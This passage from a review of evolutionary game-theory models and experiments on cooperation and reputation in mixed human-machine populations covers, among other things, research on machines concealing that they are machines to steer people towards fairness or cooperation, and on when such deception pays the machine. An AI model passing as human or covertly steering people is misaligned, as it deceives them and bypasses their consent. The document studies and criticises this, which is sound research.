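This work involved no human subjects. The model represents people with a copying rule, and the results depend on that rule. Pires and Santos urge caution in basing policy on game-theoretical models and call for more experiments with people and machines. They also see an ethical problem in letting autonomous systems decide which conduct deserves punishment, even if discriminating machines would make people more cooperative.

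The population is well mixed, so any two players are equally likely to meet. People cannot keep to their friends, leave a partner who refuses them or move to a community with fewer machines. In real populations, defectors would probably find fewer victims and a few helpful machines would reach fewer people.

Everyone in the model also judges by the same norm, but machines built on language models may not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperation Through Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises a talk by Santos, reports that the norms language models apply vary greatly, both between models and within the same model, and that this variation strongly affects cooperation.

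Finally, the machines never adapt. Pires defends this as an abstraction, since a machine may use any learning method internally and still end up with a stable strategy. But that strategy depends on how people respond to the machine.

### Children, a robot and a reputation

Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested how people respond to a machine's record, and then what a learning machine could learn from those responses. They recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a primary school. Each child watched a small robot called Dash play a game with another child, then played the same game with the robot. The researchers excluded 15 children who had not followed the instructions, leaving 116.

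Each player had three LEGO bricks and chose whether to play them. If both played, each ended up with five. A player who played alone lost all three, and a player who held back kept them. The researchers told the other child to play every time, while the robot played in half of the demonstrations and held back in the rest. Of the children who had seen the robot play, 81% played their own bricks with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it hold back.

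So children used what the robot had done to someone else when deciding how to treat it. But this game is a stag hunt, not a donation game. If the robot plays, a child gets five bricks by playing and three by holding back, so playing is the selfish choice whenever the child thinks the robot is more than 60% likely to play. The children may have used the robot's record only to predict what it would do next. In the donation game, they would have to give something up because of that record. The experiment also does not test hidden machines, because the children could see that their partner was a robot. It involved one school and one round of play, and a researcher outside the room operated the robot by remote control.

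Neto and colleagues then simulated a robot learning whether to cooperate with partners who responded as the children had. A robot that has just cooperated gets 4.05 bricks on average by cooperating again (81% of five), compared with three for holding back. One that has just held back gets only 1.8 by cooperating, so it has to accept a loss for one round to restore its reputation. Because of this loss, algorithms that judge an action by its immediate reward can learn not to cooperate.

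Over 2,000 rounds, an algorithm that usually repeats whichever action has worked best, and occasionally tries another at random, cooperated about 95% of the time. One that gives extra weight to actions it has tried less often cooperated 93% of the time. Thompson sampling, which chooses according to how likely it estimates each action is to be the better one, cooperated only about 60% of the time. Neto and colleagues had tuned the first two for cooperation in this game. When they varied how often partners forgave a refusal or rewarded cooperation, no algorithm did best in every case.

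## Machines as judges when each person keeps a private view

In the 2024 model, each player had one label that everyone agreed on. When people form their own opinions instead, a good person can lose their reputation for refusing to help a free-rider, a problem researchers call the punishment dilemma. A machine that meets many people and keeps one consistent set of judgments might ease it.

### The punishment dilemma

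In the earlier example, Ana lost her good reputation with Carla by refusing to help Ben, because they disagreed about him. If Carla now refuses to help Ana, everyone who still thinks well of Ana will think less of Carla too. But if Ana had helped Ben, he would have free-ridden without penalty.

When people keep private views, a few disagreements can grow until reputations no longer identify defectors. Suppose that everyone discriminates and uses stern judging, and that each person thinks well of a share r of the others, independently of what anyone else thinks. A donor then looks good to an observer only if the two agree about the recipient. They both think well of the recipient with probability r², and both think badly with probability (1 − r)², so the new share of good opinions is r² + (1 − r)². If r starts at 98%, it falls to 96%, 92%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and finally 50% as everyone takes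 turns as donor. By then a defector would also look good half the time, so discriminators can no longer single out defectors.

Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the recipient, so two observers of the same act judge it the same way. But, as described earlier, it also penalizes people who refuse to help defectors. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) proposes a compromise in which observers score a donor only if they think well of the recipient, and otherwise leave the donor's label unchanged. That would protect Ana from observers who share her opinion of Ben, but not from Carla, who thinks well of him.

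### One machine among a hundred people

Pires and Santos's 2025 model has 100 people with private views of one another and one machine, which can also represent many copies that share their records. A person's partner is the machine with probability τ (tau) and another person otherwise. People judge each other by one of the four norms, but they always judge the machine by image scoring. Pires and Santos chose this because research suggests that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by what they do. In the main runs people cannot copy the machine, so it influences them only through whom it helps and how its behaviour affects labels.

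Without a machine, people hardly cooperated under simple standing, shunning or stern judging, even when the recipient gained far more than the helper gave up. Cooperation was higher under image scoring but stayed below 65%. Adding a discriminating machine raised cooperation under all four norms. Under image scoring and simple standing, a low τ was enough. Under stern judging and shunning, a higher τ was needed, and cooperation then jumped from almost no one to almost everyone. A machine that always helped lowered cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that never helped lowered it in most cases.

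A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the norms differ. Suppose that everyone defects and one person starts helping everybody. Helping costs c per turn as donor, and only the machine pays anything back. It does so in a share τ of the person's turns as recipient, provided that it has the person down as good. Helping therefore pays when

τ × b × (helper's chance of a good label − defector's chance) > c,

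where both labels are the machine's own. The machine always counts itself as good, so whoever refuses it gets a bad label in its records and whoever helps it gets a good one. The table assumes that b is three times c and leaves out errors.

| Norm | Defector's chance of a good label | Helper's chance of a good label | τ above which helping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Simple standing | (1 − τ)/(2 − τ) | 1 | 50% |
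| Shunning | 0 | τ | 58% |
| Stern judging | (1 − τ)/(2 − τ) | 1/(2 − τ) | 67% |

Under shunning, the machine labels all defectors bad, so a helper gets a good label only by helping the machine. Under stern judging, helping defectors often gives the helper a bad label, and defectors often get a good label for refusing to help one another.

Once nearly everyone helps, the machine labels all helpers good and a lone defector bad, so a τ of 33% is enough under any of the norms to keep a defector from doing better than the helpers. Under stern judging, both universal defection and universal helping can therefore last when τ is between 33% and 67%, which fits the sudden jump that Pires and Santos found. The calculation leaves out people who discriminate. They also reward a good label, which probably explains why a lower τ is enough in the full model under simple standing.

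### What happens to agreement

Disagreement fell under simple standing because people came to agree that defectors were bad. When b was three times c, everyone defected without the machine. With the machine, most people always helped and a minority discriminated. Pires and Santos interpret this as delegation, in which people leave the punishing to the machine and can safely help everyone. If so, the society depends on the machine's operator. Switching the machine off would leave many people who always help, and defectors could exploit them.

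Disagreement also fell under stern judging. If observers judge the machine only by what it does, they agree about it, and so they also agree about anyone who helps or refuses it. Under shunning, disagreement rose along with cooperation. Before the machine arrived, people agreed that nearly everyone was bad, which did little to support cooperation.

### If people cannot tell which partner is the machine

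Everyone in this model knows when they are dealing with the machine. Pires and Santos did not test a hidden machine, so we can only infer which of their results would hold if people did not know.

The thresholds in the table should still hold, because they depend on how the machine judges people, not on how people judge the machine. The machine would still have to recognise each person it met, and its copies would have to share what they knew. A τ of a third or more would also mean that machines took part in a large fraction of all encounters.

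The gain in agreement is less secure. People would presumably judge a hidden machine as they judge a person, and Pires and Santos ran that case as a comparison. Cooperation under simple standing was higher than before. Under stern judging, cooperation rose sharply at a lower ratio of benefit to cost, but disagreement stayed at its maximum and people's labels still did not show who was cooperative. Under shunning, cooperation needed a higher ratio than before, and results under image scoring did not change.

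Even this comparison treats the machine as a single partner with one reputation in each person's mind. A hidden machine with 50 accounts would have 50, so Ana might trust one account and refuse another. People could also copy the machine, as in the 2024 model, which would increase its influence, whether good or bad.

### Language models as donors

A designer who wants a discriminating machine may build it on a language model, which has its own tendencies. In Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 donor game, agents saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. This let them distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one. When agents saw only one step, cooperation grew less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and not at all among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

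Initial generosity also seemed to matter. Claude agents built up cooperation in the three runs where the first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average, and failed in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to destroy some of a recipient's, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer, while Claude agents almost never did and ended up somewhat richer.

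Some language models cooperate with strangers whatever the strangers have done. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. A Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and a Gemma model's rate fell from 93% to 88%. Such a machine resembles the agent that always helps, which lowered cooperation in Pires and Santos's model.

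Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip could make self-interested agents discriminate. A donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5, and no pair met twice. Only the two participants saw what the donor did, but in one condition the recipient then posted a public message about it, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight language models never helped. With gossip, agents on all eight models helped between 60% and 100% of the time. Agents on DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping.

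Theory predicts that gossip can sustain cooperation only if agents weight the next round at more than c/b of the present one, which is 0.2 here. The DeepSeek agents helped 80% of the time when the weight was 0.5 and never when it was 0.1, and o4-mini agents behaved similarly. GPT-4o mini agents almost always helped at either weight, which is generous but leaves them open to exploitation.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism. Agents on most of the models still earned more than the attackers, because they checked gossip against their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when a 1 or 0 replaced the messages, unless the agents knew in advance which number meant good, and even then several models did worse than with words. This setup seems to fall between public and private reputation, since all agents read the same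 reports but each draws its own conclusions.

A partner's actions can still outweigh their reputation. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had language models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, after telling them that the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. Overall, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with those of bad reputation. The partner's play made a much larger difference, with cooperation at 91.2% against a generous script and 17.7% against an exploitative one. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good. The reputation came from a supposed questionnaire,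 not a record of helping others, so the experiment is only an indirect test of indirect reciprocity.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also act only as an observer, for instance when someone asks a chatbot whether a colleague behaved badly. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helped or refused to help another, whose reputation was given. The models had to label the first person good or bad.

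Almost all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone adopts one model's norm. With public reputations and b at five times c, the cooperation index was about 0.96 for norms near stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. With private reputations, Llama 3.3 70B's norm, the best under public reputations, produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, sustained a moderate level. So giving everyone the same judge does not make them agree if each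 person consults it separately. Carla's chatbot would start from Carla's belief that Ben is good, and Ana's from the opposite belief, so people have to share the verdicts and not only the rule.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but somewhat newer ones were similarly lenient in a harder setting. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members can each pay into a common pot, which then grows and is split equally. They found that cooperation withstands free-riders most reliably under norms where a player in good standing contributes if all the others are good and withholds if exactly one is bad. Withholding over a single bad member keeps free-riders from getting established.

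Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge moves in a three-player version, 50 times for each situation. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the others' reputations. When the researchers explained the theory or the goal of resisting free-riders, the models accepted withholding more often if both other players had bad reputations, but only in a minority of cases if just one did. The researchers conclude that such models are too forgiving to be reliable arbiters.

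In the same model, leniency can also help. Under 12 of the 128 most stable combinations of norm and strategy, a population where nearly everyone is labelled bad can get stuck, because bad players need good partners to redeem themselves. Occasionally labelling a bad player good by mistake helps the population escape. The group model also assumes shared reputations. If reputations were private, a donor and an observer would have to agree about every other member of the group, so they would probably disagree more often than in pairs about who was right to withhold.

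### One verdict for everyone

People might pay to agree on one another's reputations. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) calculates how much more a population earns when an institution broadcasts everyone's reputation than when people judge privately. Rational people would accept a tax, up to a limit, to fund the institution, which could audit tax dodgers and give them bad labels.

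Gossip can also produce agreement without a central judge. In the simulation by Pires and colleagues, a randomly chosen person adopts someone else's opinions at each step. After as many steps as there are people, 37% of the original disagreement remains, and after three times as many, 5% remains. But which opinion spreads is a matter of chance, so if 30% of people think badly of Ana at the start, there is a 30% chance that everyone will end up thinking badly of her.

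If everyone relied on a single machine to judge others, they would all share its errors. Suppose any verdict on Ana is wrong one time in a hundred. If a hundred people judge her separately, about one of them will wrongly refuse to help her. If all hundred rely on the same system, she usually has no trouble, but one time in a hundred everybody refuses her. The average number of refusals is the same, but when everybody refuses her, she has nobody left to ask. The models of Pires and Santos understate the harm that a rating kept on file would do, because a label in those models lasts only until the person next acts as a donor.

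Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems, is a reason to take this seriously. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates at which hiring systems shut groups of applicants out altogether. Errors in reputation judgements could also fall unevenly across groups, because nearly all the models that Pires and colleagues tested judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

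Models from several companies might not give independent opinions, since separately trained models often answer alike. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, the 21 models would look nearly interchangeable in a test using only good recipients and quite different in one using bad ones.

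Whoever writes the instructions for a shared judge also influences its norm. When Pires and colleagues told the models they tested to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. That is a sensible choice where people keep private views, but when everyone shared one public verdict, image scoring produced only about half as much cooperation as stern judging.

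## A model in which machines may conceal what they are

In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) studied machines that choose whether to tell people what they are, a choice the machines in Pires and Santos's models never make. The machines in Cimpeanu and Stewart's study try to make people fairer to one another, and the researchers worked out when a machine does better by admitting that it is one.

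### The ultimatum game with machines in it

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Each person in the model plays both roles, always offers the same share p, and always refuses any offer below a threshold q. (This q is not the chance of knowing someone's reputation.) Neither p nor q can exceed one half.

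People copy others who earn more, and occasionally change their offer or threshold by half a percentage point. They know nothing about their partners. Without machines, such a population tends to end up at p = q = 0, where proposers keep everything, because a responder who accepts a small offer earns more than one who refuses it. Reputation matters in this game too, since fairer splits can evolve if players know which offers a responder has accepted before.

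Machines take part in a share γ (gamma) of each person's encounters, 10% in the main simulations. As responders, they accept an offer p with probability

f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(θ(p_c − p))),

where p_c is the offer they accept half the time and θ (theta) sets how sharply acceptance rises around it. As proposers, they estimate each person's threshold and offer exactly that, so people who demand more get more. In one turn in each role with a machine, a person earns (1 − p)f(p) + αq on average, where α (alpha) is the chance that the machine doesn't guess the threshold too low.

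Here β (beta) is the chance that a person knows the partner is a machine. Cimpeanu and Stewart call this the machine's honesty. In earlier sections, β stood for the weight people give to earnings when they copy others.

### Three outcomes when nobody knows

With fully hidden machines (β = 0), the population can end up in three ways, depending on the offers and thresholds it starts with.

Fairness may spread, so that everyone offers and demands the same share r. This share satisfies

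(1 − r)f′(r) = f(r) + (1 − γ)/γ.

The left side is what a proposer gains when a slightly higher offer makes machines more likely to accept. The right side is the cost of paying that higher offer to machines that would have accepted anyway and to people, who outnumber machines nine to one when γ is 0.1. The gain can cover this cost only if acceptance rises steeply with the offer. With p_c at 0.25, θ must be about 50 or more. At a θ of 100, people end up offering and demanding about 27%, just above the level the machines' designer chose.

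People may also remain selfish, at p = q = 0. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that machines are certain to move a population away from selfishness only if γ exceeds 1/(f′(0) − f(0) + 1). With p_c = 0.25 and θ = 10, this threshold is 62% of all encounters.

In the third outcome, which Cimpeanu and Stewart call "unintended consequences", people make offers that machines accept and other people refuse. It can begin when thresholds are higher than offers. People then refuse one another's offers, even slightly better ones, so only machines reward a change in strategy. Machines offer more to anyone who demands more, so people's thresholds climb to one half. People's offers settle at the level that earns most from machines, about 41% when p_c is 0.25 and θ is 10.

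So Ana offers 41% to everyone and demands 50% from everyone. Machines accept her offer 83% of the time and offer her the 50% she wants. Other people also demand 50%, so she and they refuse each other's offers. Ana treats people and machines alike and need not know that machines exist, though Cimpeanu and Stewart describe this pattern as fairness towards machines and selfishness towards people.

If machines always guess her threshold correctly, she earns about 0.10 for one turn in each role under the model's payoff formula. In the selfish population she would earn 0.91, because every deal there goes through and she is the proposer half the time. Machines meant to spread fairness can therefore leave people much worse off than if the machines had no effect.

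The trap depends on people changing in small steps. If Ana switched straight to offering half, everyone would accept, and she would earn about 0.55. But she can raise her offer by only half a point at a time, and every step before the last slightly lowers what she earns from machines without raising what she earns from people.

Setting p_c at 0.5 removes this outcome. Machines then accept an offer of 41% only 29% of the time, so people do better by raising their offers until they reach one half. An offer of one half meets the highest possible threshold, and people accept one another's offers. Fairness can still fail. With θ at 10, the share of machines needed to guarantee an escape from selfishness rises from 62% to 94%, because strict machines reward people for coming close to an equal split but hardly reward a selfish person's first small improvement.

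### When honesty pays

If β is above zero, some people know they are dealing with a machine and may treat it differently. In the model, they multiply their offer by 1 + c_p and also change their threshold. Honesty may also help the machine estimate what people will accept. Cimpeanu and Stewart write this gain as ε, the share of wrong guesses that honesty corrects.

The machine's average earnings change linearly with β, so against any given person it does best by being always honest (β = 1) or always deceptive (β = 0). The example rows below use the paper's payoff formula with p_c = 0.25, θ = 10 and ε = 0.1, and assume that people who don't recognise the machine offer it 40% and demand 40%.

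| Offer to a known machine | Demand from a known machine | When honesty pays the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 36% | Always |
| 38% | 40% | Only if it guesses thresholds correctly less than 53% of the time |
| 34% | 28% | Only if it guesses them correctly more than 28% of the time |
| 34% | 40% | Never |

When people offer slightly less to a known machine, honesty is worthwhile only if the machine makes many wrong guesses that honesty could correct. When they offer less but also demand much less, an accurate machine benefits more, because more of its cheaper offers succeed. (The paper defines c_q as a rise in the threshold but reverses its sign when it derives these conditions. Its claim that honesty always pays when both changes are positive makes sense only with the reversed sign, where people demand less.)

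Cimpeanu and Stewart conclude that honesty is often the better choice if people don't react too strongly and honesty improves the machine's guesses. If people don't react at all, the machine gains ε(1 − α)(1 − q) by being honest. This gain falls to zero as α approaches 1, so a machine that already reads people perfectly has no such reason to be honest. They warn that the incentive can shift as machines become more capable.

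These conditions concern the machine's own earnings, not how fair people become to one another. A machine might earn as much by being honest about what it is as by concealing it, and still have less influence on the population.

### Deception in the donation game

Cimpeanu and Stewart then turned to a donation game that the same two players repeat indefinitely. The person stays only if they receive at least a share q of the pair's total earnings, while the machine's target is at least half. The researchers asked how often a randomly drawn strategy that responds only to the previous round would satisfy both conditions. When b/c is 1.5 and q is 0.4, about one in 10,000 does.

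Honesty made such strategies even rarer, except when people responded by accepting a smaller share or by making cooperation more productive. This is the basis for the finding that deception makes it easier to steer people towards cooperation, which applies to a machine that has to find a good strategy by chance. A designer who can calculate one, as Cimpeanu and Stewart do, may lose much less by being honest. The effect of honesty also depends on how much people change their behaviour when they know their partner is a machine, which the experiments with true and false labels in the next section measure.

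### Helping everyone or only the deserving

The machines in this model are selective, since they give more to people who demand more. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compares a selective "discriminatory" AI, which helps only people who cooperate, with an unconditional "Samaritan" AI, which helps everyone. In that paper's model, people can only cooperate or defect, and they copy others, including machines.

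The better type of machine depends on how strongly earnings influence whom people copy. Take an example with 100 people and 30 machines, where the benefit of help is five times its cost, calculated with formulas from *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work. If the weight on earnings is 0.1, people copy someone who earns one point more 52.5% of the time. In the long run, they almost always cooperate when the machines are Samaritans, and cooperate 77% of the time when the machines are discriminatory. If the weight is 1, people copy the higher earner 73% of the time. In the long run, they then hardly ever cooperate when the machines are Samaritans, and almost always do when the machines are discriminatory.

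Samaritan machines always cooperate, so they set an example that a defector may copy. But they also cooperate with defectors, so defecting always earns more. Discriminatory machines set no example, because each does whatever its partner does, but they reward cooperation. Examples matter more when people give earnings little weight in choosing whom to copy, and rewards matter more when they give earnings a lot of weight. The review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, also concludes that the advantage of unconditional cooperators depends on this weight.

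Machines that always help did little good in Pires and Santos's 2024 model, where people can also discriminate by reputation and unconditional help gives them less reason to. In the model by Zimmaro and colleagues, only the machines can discriminate, so copying a machine that always helps is an improvement.

Zimmaro and colleagues also found that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation is higher if they disregard the machines' earnings. Samaritans earn less than defectors, which gives people who compare earnings a reason not to copy them. A recognised Samaritan could therefore do more good than a hidden one, provided that people treat it as an example to follow and not as a competitor.

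Experiments in two papers cast doubt on that. In both studies reported in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, generous agents made people less biased towards their own group because people reciprocated the generosity, not because they imitated it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemma games with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people draw from one another, though the fair agents sometimes broke promises.

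### Generous proposers and strict responders

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) returned to the ultimatum game in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, but kept proposers and responders separate, as with employers and job applicants. Their model has 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the sum, and responders either insist on half or accept as little as a tenth.

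When people attended very closely to earnings (a weight of 100), machines that always offered half had no effect, because they offered the same to responders who would have settled for less, so insisting on half brought no advantage. Machines that refused anything below half worked because they made low offers fail, but Song and colleagues found that it took at least 58 of them. About eight discriminatory proposers, which offer half only to responders who insist on it, had the same effect.

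The paper's payoff formulas suggest that both numbers are too low, though the ranking holds. If all human responders accept a tenth, a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/(100 + M) against M strict machines, and a fair offer earns 0.5, so fair offers do better only when M exceeds 80. If all human proposers offer a tenth, holding out for a fair offer earns more only with more than 25 discriminatory machines. Because people's choices depend so heavily on earnings, chance will rarely lead them to adopt fairness while it still earns less.

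Discriminatory proposers were also more sensitive to the size of the offers. Across many settings, they led to almost complete fairness in about 50% of cases, compared with 88% for unconditional machines. The comparison is skewed in favour of the unconditional machines, because their settings included mixtures of up to 100 proposers and 100 responders.

Song and colleagues call the strict responders Samaritans because they follow a fixed rule, but refusing a low offer punishes the proposer. So "unconditional" describes both machines that are generous to everyone and machines that hold everyone to the same standard, and only the second kind gives people a reason to change.

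The deadlock of low offers and high thresholds that Cimpeanu and Stewart found almost never lasted in this model, probably because a proposer here can raise an offer from a tenth to a half in one move. When all responders insist on half, that move increases the proposer's earnings from zero to 0.5. This is further evidence that the deadlock depends on people changing only in small steps.

### Steering people without telling them

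Cimpeanu and Stewart say their machines nudge people. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines nudges, roughly, as ways of changing behaviour without removing any choices. People in the ultimatum game can still offer whatever they like, although the machines change what each offer earns. On the "liberal paternalist" view, nudging is acceptable because it leaves people free while guiding them towards choices that are better for them.

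Cimpeanu and Stewart stress that deception in their model always serves fairness, and they suggest that machines should perhaps sometimes play a human role in anonymous settings. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports user studies in which lay people were at least open to an agent deceiving them if this was guaranteed to benefit the team. But the book questions whether anyone can give this guarantee, since the agent may have faulty information or overlook something. People may then judge it more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. In the ultimatum game, the guarantee can fail even when every machine works as designed, because the population may end up in the deadlock.

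The objection from autonomy applies even when concealment leads to good outcomes. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), on bots that pose as people in experiments, argues that researchers deceive participants because they expect that participants would behave differently if they knew. The deception therefore bypasses a decision that belongs to the participants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise holds that manipulating people fails to respect their autonomy, even when it does them no harm. It treats concealment as a common sign of manipulation, though neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

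Concealment is easier to defend for a single refusal than for a coordinated group of machines. People online constantly influence one another without explaining their motives, and a machine that rejects a low offer is acting as a proud stranger might. But the designer of a coordinated group decides, by setting p_c, whether a population comes to regard 27% or 50% as a fair share. People who don't know about the machines can't object to that choice or, if it leads to deadlock, identify the cause.

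## Prisoner's dilemmas with true and false labels

Machines and people play differently, so comparing how people treat each does not isolate the effect of the label. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated the label's effect from that of the partner's play by telling some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine and lying to others. The participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the cooperator earns none. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but partners who meet again can retaliate.

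The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each played at least 50 rounds with one partner and could not switch. Labels may have a different effect over time when people can choose their partners.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

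The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Across both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with people, mainly because cooperation between people decayed while the bots kept it steady. But partners labelled as bots drew about ten percentage points less cooperation. People cooperated more with bots presented as human than with real people, and less with bots they knew were bots. By the end, the openly labelled bots had caught up with the human pairs, but only because cooperation in the human pairs had fallen. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency, which they measure as the cooperation a partner elicits.

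The label made no significant difference to people's first move. In the second and third rounds, they cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done so far, and the gap lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds. The bots' algorithm, S++, may explain part of the gap. It has a target payoff that starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls when partners defect, which makes the algorithm less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell furthest in bots whose partners knew they were bots. A slightly less generous reply from a person can therefore make the bot less cooperative, which in turn discourages the person from cooperating.

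The researchers also truthfully told another 190 people that they were facing a bot, and added that data suggested people did better if they treated it like a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who got no advice.

### Consent to being deceived

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with machines may decide whether machines can hide what they are to make cooperation easier, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. Yet people cannot decide one encounter at a time, since a machine that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. The researchers cite a precedent in orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury cannot see a musician's gender. They concede that the screen serves fairness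 as well as efficiency, whereas hiding a machine may conflict with respect for the people it deceives.

The argument shows that consent must come in advance, but not that it must be collective. A website could ask each member once whether hidden machines may approach them, and keep the machines away from anyone who declines. If a majority decided for everyone, the policy would override the autonomy of those who voted against it.

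Advance consent also covers only what people had in mind when they gave it. The bots in the experiment rewarded cooperation, but the same permission would allow a machine designed to exploit its partners. A policy would have to limit what hidden machines may do, and someone would have to know which accounts are machines to enforce those limits. Third parties who never consented are also affected, because they may judge a person by how that person treats a hidden machine.

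A public policy would also change what people believe, because they would know that any partner might be a machine. In the experiment, people paired with a hidden bot were told it was human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the policy case in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. They had 2,905 people play five short games for money, including a prisoner's dilemma. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still collected the earnings.

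When players knew which decisions were ChatGPT's, they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a person. In a game about trusting a partner with money, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a person. Other players knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT. These players expected partners to do this often, and partners did it 41% of the time, but the players still behaved much as they would towards a person. An index of how their choices affected payoffs was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for choices directed at people.

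So cooperation can survive when people know in general that some partners are machines, which supports the idea of a policy better than the original experiment does. But every machine here acted for a person who received the money, and the players met only once. Petrova (2026) notes in a news report on the study, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, that people might adapt if they dealt with the same program for longer. Concealment also slightly increased delegation to machines, from 38% of the time when the partner would know to 41% when the partner would not.

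### Distrust or exploitation

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people each play 50 rounds against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based program and 50 against a language model. All three partners were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score, so only the label differed. People cooperated 54.0% of the time with the "human", 47.7% with the language model and 47.5% with the "rule-based program". They also took about 21% longer to decide against the "human" than against the "program".

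The men accounted for most of the gap. They cooperated 58.4% of the time with the supposed human, 51.1% with the language model and 42.4% with the supposed program. The women cooperated 52.7% of the time with the supposed program and, judging from the overall averages, about 50% with the supposed human and 44% with the language model. The paper gives 42.4% for the women's cooperation with the language model, apparently copied from the men's results. The difference between the sexes needs to be replicated in a larger sample, because the study had only 15 men and 15 women.

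People may defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage. The players in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment fit the first explanation, since they rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports the second across nine experiments, in which people expected AI partners to cooperate but cooperated less in return.

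Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, asked participants at Jaume I University in Spain what they expected their partner to do. In single-round games, people cooperated as much with an artificial agent as with a person. In repeated games, even though the agent was acting for another person, they cooperated less with it and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. Dvorak and colleagues did find a difference in single-round games, but their players chose for a human and a machine partner side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

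If people distrust labelled machines, a good record should help those machines, but if people exploit them, a record of always cooperating makes them better targets. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people knew which partners were machines, so the finding that always-cooperative agents did less well than fair ones fits the exploitation explanation.

### Machines in groups

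Labels can matter less in a group, where people may not know who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. In each round, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it among all four members, who saw only the total and not individual contributions.

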